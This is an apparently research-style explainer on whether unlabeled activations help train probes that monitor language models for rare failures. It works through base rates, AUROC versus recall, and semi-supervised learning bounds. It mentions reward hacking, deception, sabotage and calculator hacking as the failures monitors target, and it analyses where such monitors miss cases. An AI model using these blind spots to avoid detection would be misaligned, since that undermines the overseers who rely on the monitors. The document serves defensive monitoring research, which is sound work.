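# When unlabeled activations help or mislead monitors trained on few examples of failure

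## Rare failures, few labels and many unlabeled activations

Companies that run large language models watch them for misbehavior, such as cheating on a task, lying about a tool or going beyond what a user permitted. A reviewer can read the transcripts, and a small classifier can learn to distinguish failures from ordinary work using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The classifier needs examples to learn from, but there may be only a handful of confirmed failures, while a busy model produces billions of activations that nobody has reviewed. The theory of semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labeled and many unlabeled examples together, covers when unlabeled examples can make up for a shortage of labeled ones, and some of the results are discouraging.

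### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, that the model computes at one layer and one token position. Here, a record means all the activations at a chosen layer over one conversation or agent run.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the plain linear version. It has one weight vector w and one constant b. For a record with activations x₁ to xₙ, it multiplies each activation by the weights, averages over the tokens, adds the constant and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

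s = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

Training chooses w and b to minimize cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the score moves away from the label (1 for a failure, 0 for a normal case). An operator then sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every record that scores above it. Other probes change only the averaging step. Some take the highest-scoring token, and attention probes learn how much weight to give each token.

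Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI uses activation probes as the bottom layer of the system that monitors its internal traffic, with model-based reviewers and then people above them.

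The main problem is the shortage of labels. Suppose a team has ten confirmed failures and a thousand normal records, each with an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. Because there are fewer records than dimensions, barring coincidences, infinitely many weight vectors separate the two groups perfectly. Some of these detect the failure itself, while others detect an incidental feature that the ten failures share, such as a programming language. The team can't distinguish the two kinds using the training data alone.

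### Why confirmed failures are few

Most of the failures that developers track are rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehavior. One of these was "calculator hacking", in which the model calls a search tool as if it were a calculator. It turned up in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Across the kinds that OpenAI follows, rates span four orders of magnitude, and at the low end it takes a large sample to see even one case. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, work out that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a failure whose true rate is 0.003%. (Such a sample holds three cases on average, and the chance of drawing none is e⁻³, or 5%.)

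Agents show a similar pattern. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of these agents' runs over five months. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately provoking the agents.

Some failures are common, though. Reward hacking means collecting the reward for a task without doing what the task asked. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96% of runs for three open models on three agent benchmarks. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and its count includes cases where a model copied a solution from memory. Still, a team facing a failure that common can collect hundreds of labeled examples, so unlabeled data adds much less.

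Confirming failures is the other bottleneck, because flagged cases need review before they can be labeled. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for developers, warns that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. The developers of *Occamy-1.0* (2026), an open model for office work, confirmed a case of reward hacking only when they could tie a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. They left cases with missing evidence as "unknown". Careful review can also fail. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave human auditors AI assistance and 90 minutes per transcript. The auditors were more suspicious of a sabotaged transcript than an honest one only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

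Developers can use another model to label conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5 graders. This makes it practical to count failures in a million conversations. But a probe trained on these labels learns to detect what the grader recognizes, and a second kind of monitor may be most needed for the failures the grader misses.

### Three pools of data

A monitoring team has three pools of data, though descriptions of the problem tend to mention only "failures" and "normal data". Labeled failures are records from cases that someone has confirmed as misbehavior. Checked normal records come from cases that someone has examined and found to be in order. Unlabeled activations are records that nobody has checked. Most of them are normal, but a few may be failures.

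Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples alongside many negative ones, 1,750 on a spam-detection task and 340 on a test of honesty. They recommend using the large stock of normal data that any developer has. But every negative example they used came with a label from an existing dataset, so their results are evidence about checked normal records. A developer's stock is unchecked, and confirming that a record is normal takes the same kind of review as confirming that it is a failure.

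### Three uses for the unlabeled pool

A team can use unlabeled activations to learn a representation, a new encoding of each activation that may make a probe more accurate with the same number of labels. A network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a diffusion model, learns the encoding through a task that needs no labels, usually reconstructing activations or removing noise from them. The team then trains an ordinary probe on the new encoding, using its few labeled failures.

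A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets small or negative results to zero. This gives a much longer vector whose entries, the latents, are mostly zero. The decoder multiplies the latents by another matrix to produce x̂, a copy of the original activation. Training uses many unlabeled activations to adjust both matrices, reducing the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on how much of the latent vector is active. The penalty makes the copy less accurate but lets the decoder produce it from only a few latents, and each latent comes to represent one recurring direction in activation space. Tyagi and Heimersheim used an autoencoder of this kind for Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, with 16,384 latents, of which 408 are active on average. To build a probe on it, they used the labels first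 to select the 1,024 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and then to fit a linear classifier to those latents.

A diffusion model of activations learns by removing noise. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, collected one billion activations from the middle layer of a small Llama model as it processed web documents. They blended each activation z₀ with random noise ε to get (1 − t)z₀ + tε, where t is a randomly drawn mixing level between 0 and 1. Given the blend and t, a network learned to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the clean activation to the noise. Many clean activations could have produced the same blend, so the best prediction is an average over the plausible ones, and to make it the network has to learn where real activations lie. Once trained, the network can gradually turn pure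 noise into a new, realistic activation. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single graphics processor. As is common for sparse autoencoders, the training activations came from web text rather than from agents at work.

The team can also use unlabeled records as negative examples by labeling them all normal. With a million records and a base rate of 1 failure in 10,000, this mislabels 100 failures, ten times the number of labeled ones. The effect depends on whether these hidden failures resemble the ten labeled failures. If they do, 10 of the 110 records of that type carry the failure label, and no other records do. The mislabeling lowers the scores of all 110, but a reasonable classifier still ranks them above everything else. If the hidden failures are of a different kind, they train the classifier to treat that kind as normal.

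Finally, the team can model what normal activations look like and flag whatever departs from them. A simple anomaly detector estimates the mean and spread of the unlabeled activations, then measures how far each new record lies from the mean relative to that spread. A diffusion model or an autoencoder can also serve as a detector, because its error should rise on activations unlike those it trained on. This approach needs labeled failures only to test whether it works, but it depends on failures looking more unusual than harmless new activations do.

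### Scoring a detector when failures are rare

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly drawn failure higher than a randomly drawn normal case, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots recall (the share of failures caught) against the false-positive rate (the share of normal cases flagged) as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a single point on this curve. To measure it, the tester sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of normal cases exceed it, and reports the share of failures that do.

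Neither measure depends on how common failures are. The share of flags that are real depends on it heavily. Take a million records with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so that 100 are failures and 999,900 are normal, and a detector with 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 80 failures and raises 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,079 flags, 0.8% are real. In general, with base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate α, the real share is

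πr / (πr + (1 − π)α)

and when π is far below α, the false alarms swamp everything else. At 90 minutes a case, the allowance that Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors, reviewing those flags would take about 15,000 hours, more than seven years of full-time work for one person. For half the flags to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,500 normal records.

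That detector would have an excellent AUROC, close to 0.99 if the scores of failures and normal cases both followed bell curves of equal width. A worse detector can have the same AUROC. Suppose 9,999 normal records score above all 100 failures, and the failures score above the other 99% of normal records. The AUROC is then 0.99, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero. A monitor for rare failures has to operate at false-positive rates below 1%, and that range makes up only one hundredth of the area that AUROC measures.

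Published results show the same gap in milder form. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but caught only about 43% of such conversations at a 1% false-positive rate on the test datasets. Half the conversations in those test sets were positive by design, and at that proportion about 98% of the flags would be correct. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were positive, 0.4% of the flags would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

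A detector this imprecise can still be useful as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe when its score is very low or very high and send only the cases in between, under a tenth of the total, to a language model. In the worked example, a filter would cut a million records to about ten thousand before any check that needs more compute. The 20 failures it missed would not be among them, so the whole system's recall cannot exceed the filter's.

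Scarce labels also make recall hard to measure. A detector that catches 8 of 10 held-out failures has an observed recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments, reasoning that a team with a handful of positives could not spare any. They could still test on plenty of positives because spam is easy to find, but a team with only ten real failures could not.

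### The question in exact form

Extra unlabeled activations can help only if their distribution carries information about which of them are failures. The best-known assumption of this kind is the cluster assumption, that points in the same dense region mostly share a label. A team can test by comparison whether the distribution is informative for a given monitor.

To test whether unlabeled activations improve recall on known and new kinds of failure, we can compare two detectors at the same false-positive rate α. The first is trained on a set of labeled failures and checked normal records, and the second on the same records plus a pool of unlabeled activations. Each detector's threshold is set so that a share α of normal cases exceeds it. Recall is then measured separately on known kinds of failure, which have at least one example among the labels, and on new kinds, which have none. Calculator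 hacking, for example, was a new kind when GPT-5.1 introduced it, so labels from earlier models would not have included it.

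## Assumptions under which unlabeled data reduces the need for labels

Unlabeled activations can reduce the need for labels only under some assumption that links the two. Suppose each record is represented by one vector x, such as the average of its activations. Let p(x) be the density of records at x and η(x) the probability that a record at x is a failure. A detector has to estimate η, but unlabeled data can reveal only p, and the same p is consistent with any pattern of failures. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) describes the need for a linking assumption as well accepted in the field.

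*Density-Sensitive Semisupervised Inference* (Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman, 2013) illustrates the idea with points on a plane, a few of them labeled as squares or circles. Many curves separate the squares from the circles. Adding the unlabeled points reveals two clumps. If η barely changes within a clump, the boundary has to run through the gap between them, and a few labels are enough to show which clump is squares and which is circles.

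### Four candidate links

Seeger proposed the cluster assumption in 2000 and applied it informally to any two points joined by a path through regions of relatively high density. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, made this exact by fixing a density level λ > 0 and defining the clusters as the separate connected pieces of the region where p(x) ≥ λ. The assumption is that the more probable label (failure if η(x) ≥ 1/2, normal otherwise) is the same throughout each cluster. Lowering λ enlarges the clusters and joins some of them, which makes the assumption stronger. The user has to choose λ, and unlabeled data alone cannot show whether the choice was right.

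The assumption concerns only the more probable label, so it can hold without helping to detect rare failures. Suppose failures make up 5% of records even in the region where they are most common. The more probable label is then "normal" everywhere, so the assumption holds trivially. The classifier with the lowest error flags nothing, even though a monitoring team would want to review a region with that many failures.

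Low-density separation requires the decision boundary, the surface where η crosses 1/2, to run through regions where p is low. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, treat it as an instance of the cluster assumption, since a boundary between dense clusters avoids them. Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Sued (2018), in *On semi-supervised learning*, give a formal version called the valley condition, which requires the density at any point well inside either class's region to exceed the density at any point close to the boundary by at least some fixed positive amount.

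Rare failures can still form a dense region if they bunch together. Density is mass divided by volume, so failures with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would be as dense as normal activations if they occupied a 10,000th of the volume. In 100 dimensions, a ball has a 10,000th of the volume of another if its radius is only 9% smaller. In ten dimensions, the radius would have to be 60% smaller.

The manifold assumption has a weak and a strong version, and Mey and Loog warn that people confuse them. The weak version is that the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. It does not involve labels, and knowing the surface does not by itself improve worst-case learning rates. The strong version adds that η is similar at points close together along the surface. Unlike the cluster assumption, it allows η to change gradually. For example, activations could form one continuous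 band from frank answers through evasive ones to lies, with η rising along the band. This would satisfy the strong manifold assumption but violate the cluster assumption at any λ low enough to keep the band in one piece.

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, offer a general framework in which the user supplies the link. As Mey and Loog present it, the user writes down a function χ(h, x), between 0 and 1, that measures how compatible a classifier h is with the data at x. Averaging over the unlabeled pool gives an unsupervised loss:

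R(h) = 1 − E[χ(h, x)]

The learner discards every classifier whose unsupervised loss exceeds a chosen limit, then uses the labels to pick among the rest. For a linear probe, χ could be 0 when w·x + b is close to zero and 1 otherwise. The unsupervised loss is then the share of unlabeled activations near the probe's boundary, so limiting it enforces low-density separation.

The saving in labels comes from having fewer classifiers to choose from. To get within ε of the best remaining classifier with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have about

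(32/ε²) · (V + ln(2/δ))

random labels. Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the remaining classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear probes on activations of 4,096 numbers have a V of 4,097. If the compatibility limit reduced V to 10, the number of labels would fall by a factor of about 300 at δ = 0.05. The error would still shrink only as 1/√n in the number of labels n, and if the best probe happened to violate the limit, the learner would have thrown it away.

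Compatibility also constrains the boundary only weakly around rare classes. If a failure cluster contains 1 in 10,000 examples, cutting through it adds at most 0.0001 to the unsupervised loss, because the boundary passes near at most that share of examples there. A limit on this loss therefore mostly controls how the boundary treats normal traffic.

Co-training fits the same framework but assumes that the input splits into two parts, each sufficient to predict the label. It discards pairs of classifiers, one for each part, that disagree on unlabeled data. Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified web pages using the text of a page as one part and the text of links pointing to it as the other. A monitoring team could use activations and transcripts as the two parts. However, a failure that shows up only in the activations would break the assumption, and a team most needs a probe for such failures.

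### Does a failure form a region of its own?

A narrow failure such as calculator hacking involves one tool and one behavior, so its activations could plausibly form a cluster. Deception seems less likely to form one, because a model can lie about a drug's side effects, a contract or a test result, and its activations vary with the subject.

Suppose that deception shifts activations by the same vector v on every topic. If v is large compared with the spread of normal activations in that direction, each topic has a cluster of honest records and a much smaller cluster of deceptive ones beside it. Under the cluster assumption, each deceptive cluster needs at least one label, so with 100 topics, ten labeled failures leave at least 90 deceptive clusters without one. If v is small compared with the spread, the deceptive records overlap with the honest ones on the same topic, and the unlabeled data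 shows no gap between them.

If a linear probe recovered v from ten labeled failures, it would detect deception on all 100 topics, which is much better than the cluster assumption allows. But this success would come from the failures sharing a direction, which is an assumption about η, not p. Unlabeled activations could still help indirectly, for example by showing which directions follow the topic, so that a learned representation can keep them separate from v.

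### When only the names of two groups are missing

Castelli and Cover (1995) worked out the value of a label in the most favorable case. In their model, as Mey and Loog restate it, each record is a failure with probability π and normal with probability 1 − π. Its activation then comes from a density f₁ for failures or f₀ for normal records, so the unlabeled pool is a sample from the mixture πf₁ + (1 − π)f₀. The crucial condition is that the mixture is identifiable, meaning that only one pair of components could have produced it. This holds for two bell curves but not if the components can have any shape, because there are then many ways to divide the same mixture in two.

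With unlimited unlabeled data, the team knows both components exactly and lacks only their names. It computes how probable the observed labels are under each of the two possible assignments, and picks the more probable one. The excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, then shrinks roughly as

( 2√(π(1 − π)) · ∫√(f₁f₀) )ⁿ

where n is the number of random labels. The integral measures how much the components overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical densities. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the factor in front of it is 0.02, so in the long run each extra label cuts the bound on the error at least fiftyfold.

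The rarity of failures helps here, because almost every random label will be "normal" and fall in the large component. That leaves the small component as the failures, without anyone having to find one.

That elimination works only because there are two components. Real traffic has many small groups of harmless records, such as poems in an uncommon language or questions about one obscure program. Even after thousands of normal labels, many small groups would still have none, so a lack of labels wouldn't identify the group that contains failures. Estimating the density well doesn't solve this. For example, the diffusion model that Luo and colleagues trained doesn't divide activations into a failure component and a normal one.

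### Voting within clusters

Rigollet's theorem allows many clusters. Suppose for now that the team knows them exactly and labels each one by a majority vote of the labeled records inside it. Let δⱼ be the mass of cluster j multiplied by how lopsided its labels are, or formally the integral of |2η(x) − 1| p(x) over the cluster. If every record in the cluster has the same label, δⱼ equals the cluster's mass. If the labels split evenly everywhere, it is zero. The expected excess error inside the clusters is then at most

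2 Σⱼ δⱼ exp(−nδⱼ²/2)

To prove the bound, let each failure label in cluster j count as +1, each normal label there as −1, and every label elsewhere as 0. The average over n random labels has an expected value of δⱼ or −δⱼ, and the vote can be wrong only if the average differs from its expected value by at least δⱼ. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent quantities is likely to be from its expected value, the probability of this is at most 2 exp(−nδⱼ²/2). A wrong vote adds δⱼ to the excess error, so multiplying this probability by δⱼ and summing over the clusters gives the bound. For two pure clusters of equal size, the bound is 0.4% with 50 labels and below 0.001% with 100.

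In practice the team has to estimate the clusters from m unlabeled records. Rigollet's method estimates the region where the density exceeds λ, trims thin fragments, merges pieces closer together than 2/log m, and then takes the votes. The theorem requires the true clusters to have some thickness and a minimum distance between them, and it gives no gain for points outside them. Estimation adds an error that shrinks only as a power of m, so m has to grow exponentially with n to preserve the exponential rate. That is tolerable when labels are scarce and unlabeled records are plentiful. The merging distance is a bigger problem, because it falls by only a third when the pool grows from a million records to a billion. A failure cluster close to a normal one would stay merged with it and be outvoted.

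### How far apart the clusters must be

Singh and colleagues address whether a learner with labels alone could do as well as a semi-supervised one, a question Rigollet's bound leaves open. They compare an upper bound on the error of a semi-supervised learner with a lower bound on the error of any supervised learner. In their model, the data come from a finite number of components, each filling a connected region of a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The target is smooth within the regions but may jump at their edges. The comparison depends mainly on the gap between regions or, if they overlap, the width of the overlap.

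What matters is how this width compares with the spacing of the data. In d dimensions, n labeled points lie roughly n^(−1/d) apart, and m unlabeled points roughly m^(−1/d) apart. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the results are:

| Gap or overlap between regions | Which data can locate the regions | Does unlabeled data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap wider than n^(−1/d) | Labeled data alone | No |
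| Gap between m^(−1/d) and n^(−1/d) | Only the unlabeled data | Yes |
| Gap or overlap narrower than m^(−1/d) | Neither | No |
| Overlap wider than m^(−1/d) | Only the unlabeled data | Yes |

Overlapping regions can still be found because the density jumps where one region starts to overlap another. For a fixed gap, unlabeled data stops helping once the labeled examples are dense enough to detect the gap without it, which is why earlier analyses of very large labeled samples found no improvement in the rate. Rare-failure monitoring has few labels, so unlabeled data may help.

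Unlabeled data can help a lot when two separate regions have opposite majority labels and the gap between them is too narrow for the labeled data to reveal. A semi-supervised learner's excess error can then fall exponentially in the number of labels, n, while no supervised learner can guarantee better than a constant times n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the data. In ten dimensions, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many labels.

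The range of gaps where unlabeled data helps also shrinks as dimension grows. With ten labels and a billion unlabeled records, the two spacings are about 0.56 and 0.006 in four dimensions, 0.89 and 0.35 in 20, and 0.999 and 0.995 in 4,096, where almost no range remains. The rates that Singh and colleagues tabulate also require m to be much larger than n^(2d). With ten labels, a billion records meet that condition only up to four dimensions.

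Activations probably don't fill all 4,096 dimensions, so a representation that compresses them could make the theorem usable again. In *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*, Epstein and Meir (2019) proved that if the original data form separate clusters and an autoencoder reconstructs new inputs well, its encoder maps most inputs to a lower-dimensional space where the clusters remain reasonably distinct. This result may not cover rare failures, since a cluster containing 1 in 10,000 inputs could fall entirely within the exceptions.

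The boundaries of small clusters are also harder to locate. Singh and colleagues assume that every component's share of the data exceeds a fixed minimum, and their constants depend on that minimum. If a failure cluster makes up 1 in 10,000 of a billion records, the team has 100,000 records from which to estimate its boundary.

### Letting the labels set the strength of the link

A team that assumes too strong a link will be confidently wrong, and one that assumes none wastes its unlabeled data. Azizyan and colleagues make the strength adjustable. They replace ordinary distance with one that shrinks in dense regions. The distance between two points is the smallest value, over all paths joining them, of the integral along the path of

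exp(−κ p(x))

where p is a smoothed density estimated from unlabeled data. At κ = 0 this is ordinary distance and there is no link. As κ grows, points joined by a dense path move closer together. The assumption is that η can't change by more than a constant times this distance.

Their estimator predicts η at a point by averaging the labels within distance h of it. Its squared error has a term proportional to h², because a larger h includes labels from less similar points, and a term proportional to N/n, because a smaller h leaves fewer labels to average. Here N is the number of balls of radius about h/2 needed to cover the data. In ordinary distance N can grow as h^(−d), but if the data concentrate near a low-dimensional set, N grows only as h^(−ξ) for some much smaller ξ. Choosing h to balance the two terms gives a squared error of about n^(−2/(2+ξ)).

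Azizyan and colleagues proved that, for a class of such concentrated distributions, no supervised learner can guarantee an error below about n^(−2/(d−1)) with n labels. With d = 20, ξ = 2 and 100 labels, and again ignoring constants, that limit is 0.62, while the bound for the semi-supervised estimator is 0.1.

The proof uses a cube whose top and bottom faces hold different values, with about n thin tendrils running between them. Each tendril touches one face, stops just short of the other, and takes the value of the face it touches. With n labels, about 60% of the tendrils contain no labeled point, so a supervised learner must guess their values. Unlabeled points show which face each tendril touches. The advantage depends on this kind of sharp structure. For smooth densities, knowing p may reduce the number of labels needed by no more than a constant factor. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably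 Help?* (Ben-David et al., 2008) proved this limit for simple classifiers on the real line.

Azizyan and colleagues choose κ by training estimators with several values of it on one set of labels and keeping the one with the lowest error on another set. The candidates include κ = 0, so the method falls back to supervised learning when the link is absent. In a simulation with 400 points on a rolled-up sheet, larger values of κ could lower the error when labels were few. With more labels, the benefit shrank, and larger values sometimes increased the error.

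Choosing κ this way adds an error of order (log n)/n, which is negligible in most problems but not when failures are rare. If 1 in 10,000 cases is a failure, a predictor that always answers "normal" has a squared error of only 1 in 10,000. Leaving out constants, (log n)/n doesn't fall below this until n reaches about 117,000. A team with ten confirmed failures therefore can't rely on this guarantee when using them to learn how strongly to trust its unlabeled data.

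### Labeling a cluster of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the most favorable assumptions hold: all failures form one pure cluster, far from everything else, and the unlabeled data reveals its outline perfectly. Its mass is 1 in 10,000. A single label from inside the cluster is then enough to classify all of it. The chance that n random labels all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

and this falls to 5% at n ≈ 30,000. A sample of that size contains three failures on average. At the 90 minutes per transcript that Shenoy and colleagues allowed their auditors, reviewing it would take 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of one person's work.

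Rigollet's bound is far more pessimistic. With δ = 1/10,000, the exponent nδ²/2 doesn't reach 1 until n is 200 million, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how little the count varies when nearly every label falls elsewhere. The bound is also on excess error, which is the wrong measure for a monitor. A classifier that misses the whole failure cluster has zero recall, but its excess error is only 0.01%, which would look excellent in most applications.

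More clusters require even more labels. If there are ten kinds of failure and each makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, getting a 95% chance of labeling at least one example of every kind takes about 53,000 random labels. If deception makes up 1 in 10,000 examples in total but is spread evenly over 100 topics, getting the same chance of labeling a deceptive example from every topic takes about 7.6 million.

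Teams find failures by searching with keywords or model graders, or by having staff provoke the model, rather than by labeling millions of records at random. This is sensible, but it breaks an assumption behind the fast rates. Azizyan and colleagues explicitly assume that the missing labels are "missing completely at random", so the labeled records are a fair sample of the whole pool.

A targeted search can mislead a cluster vote. Suppose coding sessions form a cluster with 5% of all traffic, and 1 in 1,000 of them is a failure. A keyword search finds eight of those failures, and reviewers have also checked five normal sessions from the same cluster. The vote is eight to five for "failure", so the detector flags the whole cluster, which is 5% of all traffic. The team could correct this by weighting each label by the inverse of the probability that its session was selected, if it knew these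 probabilities and none were zero. But a keyword search has zero probability of selecting a failure that doesn't contain the keywords.

Cholaquidis and colleagues proved a result for a small, fixed labeled set, which need not be a random sample, and an unlabeled pool that grows without limit. Their algorithm repeatedly picks an unlabeled point near the labeled ones, choosing one whose neighbors' labels agree most strongly, and gives it the majority label. It continues until every point is labeled. In the limit, the error matches that of the best possible classifier if the valley condition and some regularity conditions hold, every initial label is the one that the best classifier would give, and each class has a labeled point well inside its region. If a class consists of several disconnected regions, each region needs its own labeled point.

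A targeted search can meet these conditions, but a team can't easily verify that it has. Which examples are labeled matters a great deal in practice. Cholaquidis and colleagues tested the algorithm on recordings of spoken letters, separating letters whose names rhyme with "e" from most of the others. They used ten labeled recordings per class and about 2,200 unlabeled ones, and repeated the test with 100 random choices of the labeled set. The error ranged from 2.8% to 24.7% and averaged 13.0%. A nearest-neighbor classifier trained on labeled sets of the same size averaged 14.4%, so the choice of labels made far more difference than the use of unlabeled data.

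The unlabeled pool can also guide the search for failures. If it divides into 2,000 clusters, reviewing one record from each takes 3,000 hours at the same 90 minutes per record, a fifteenth of the time needed to review 30,000 random records. This is certain to find a failure if any cluster contains only failures. But if the clustering puts the failures in a group with many more normal records, the one record drawn from that group will almost certainly be normal.

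## Proofs that unlabeled data can be worth little or do harm

Unlabeled data can be useless, meaning that the best method that uses it needs about as many labels as the best method that ignores it. It can also do harm, by causing a particular method to make more errors than it would without the unlabeled pool. Whether the pool is useless depends on the information it contains, while harm depends on the method because, as Ben-David et al. point out, a learner can always ignore the pool.

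### Setting a threshold on one score

The best-known uselessness result concerns a problem that every monitoring team faces, choosing a threshold on a single score. Suppose that every failure scores above some unknown cutoff, every normal record scores below it, and the scores have a smooth distribution. The team labels random records and wants a threshold that, with probability 1 − δ, misclassifies at most a share ε of traffic. Ben-David et al. show that

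ln(1/δ) / ε

labels are enough for a team that knows nothing about the distribution. An algorithm that knows the distribution exactly, as if from an infinite unlabeled pool, still needs about half as many.

Halving the number of labels needed is a modest saving when failures are rare. If 1 in 10,000 cases is a failure, a team that wants to be 95% sure of catching at least half the failures can aim for an error rate of at most 1 in 20,000. About 60,000 labeled examples, drawn at random, are enough if the team doesn't know the data distribution. If it knows the distribution perfectly, the proven bounds imply that it needs between 23,000 and 37,000.

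The proof starts by stretching the axis. Replace each score by the share of traffic that scores below it, and any smooth distribution becomes uniform between 0 and 1, while a threshold remains a threshold. All smooth distributions are therefore equally hard, however many clumps and gaps they have. Now suppose the true cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere. The labels show only which gap between neighboring labeled records contains it. Any guess is within ε of the cutoff only if the cutoff lies in a window of width 2ε, so a wide gap leaves a large chance of error. Averaged over random samples of n labels, the chance of missing the target is at least

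½ (1 − 2ε)ⁿ

and pushing this below δ takes roughly ln(1/δ)/(2ε) labels. Knowing the distribution helps only in choosing where to cut inside the gap. The informed algorithm splits the gap's traffic in half, while the uninformed one picks an end of the gap and can be wrong by all of it.

The result depends on allowing every possible cutoff. If the team also knew that exactly 1 in 10,000 records is a failure, it could set the threshold from the distribution alone, at the score that 1 in 10,000 records exceed. The theorem excludes such assumptions linking labels to the distribution. The theorem also assumes that a perfect threshold exists. When the scores of failures and normal records overlap, the number of labeled examples required grows to the order of ln(1/δ)/ε², whether or not the team knows the distribution.

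Ben-David et al. conjectured that a similar limit holds for every class of classifiers, with unlabeled data saving at most a constant factor that depends on the class. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) supports the pessimistic view by showing that, for a class with VC dimension V, no semi-supervised method can guarantee an expected error that falls faster than V/n on every distribution. A supervised method already achieves that rate.

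### How large can a constant be?

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, confirmed much of the conjecture and showed where it fails. If some classifier in the class labels every record correctly, and the supervised learner is allowed twice the error, then knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of order V · log(1/ε). This result is slightly weaker than the conjecture, because the factor depends on the target error ε as well as on the class. The factor can also be large. V is 4,097 for linear probes on 4,096 numbers, so the theorem doesn't rule out a thousandfold reduction, from 10,000 labels to ten. In 2020, Mey and Loog listed the case where no classifier in the class is perfect as an open problem.

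For classes with infinite VC dimension, the saving has no limit. Darnstädt and colleagues constructed an example in which each record is a string of bits and each classifier reads one bit. Each bit is independently 1 with its own probability, which falls slowly from 1/2 along a hidden ordering of the positions. A learner with unlabeled records can find the positions that are rarely 1 and treat all the classifiers that read them as "always 0". The number of remaining candidates then depends on ε, not on the length of the strings. A supervised learner has only its few labeled records. If the strings are long enough, a huge number of positions match the labels by chance, and the learner's error approaches that of a coin flip.

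Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, measured the gap for strings of n bits. In their distributions one bit is a fair coin, and every other bit is 1 with a small probability ε. An algorithm that knows the distribution needs 12 ln(2/δ)/ε labels to reach an error of 4ε, whatever the value of n. A supervised learner can fail with up to

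ln n / (3 ln(1/ε))

labels, so its requirement grows with the logarithm of n. Since the VC dimension of this class is about log₂ n, the gap is about as large as the upper bound from Darnstädt and colleagues allows.

If each latent of a sparse autoencoder counts as either active or inactive, choosing one as a failure detector is much like choosing one bit out of n. In the autoencoder that Tyagi and Heimersheim used, about 2.5% of the 16,384 latents are active on average. With ε at 2.5%, the theorem applies only to autoencoders with at least 39 million latents, and even at that size it rules out learning from one label but not from two. A direct count shows the difficulty better. If irrelevant latents fired independently on 2.5% of records, about ten of the 16,384 would be active on both of two given failures, and the expected number active on all of three failures would be 0.25. Real latents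 are not independent, though, and three failures from the same kind of coding session would share many active latents.

The way these proofs save labels is a bigger drawback for monitoring. The learner treats every rarely active bit as interchangeable with "always 0", because confusing two such bits adds at most 2ε to the error. A latent that fires only on a failure with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is such a bit. Discarding it barely raises the error but reduces recall to zero. To keep it, the team would have to set ε below 1 in 10,000, and the guarantee would then require more than 440,000 labels (12 ln(2/δ)/ε at δ = 5%).

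If any pattern of labels is possible, even the constant-factor advantage of knowing the distribution disappears. Golovnev and colleagues proved that for the class of all functions on a finite set, a supervised learner that fits its labels perfectly needs no more labels than a learner that knows the distribution, provided the supervised learner is allowed twice the error and twice the chance of failure. In this class, neither the distribution nor the labels on some records give any information about the labels on the others.

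### When the learning rate improves

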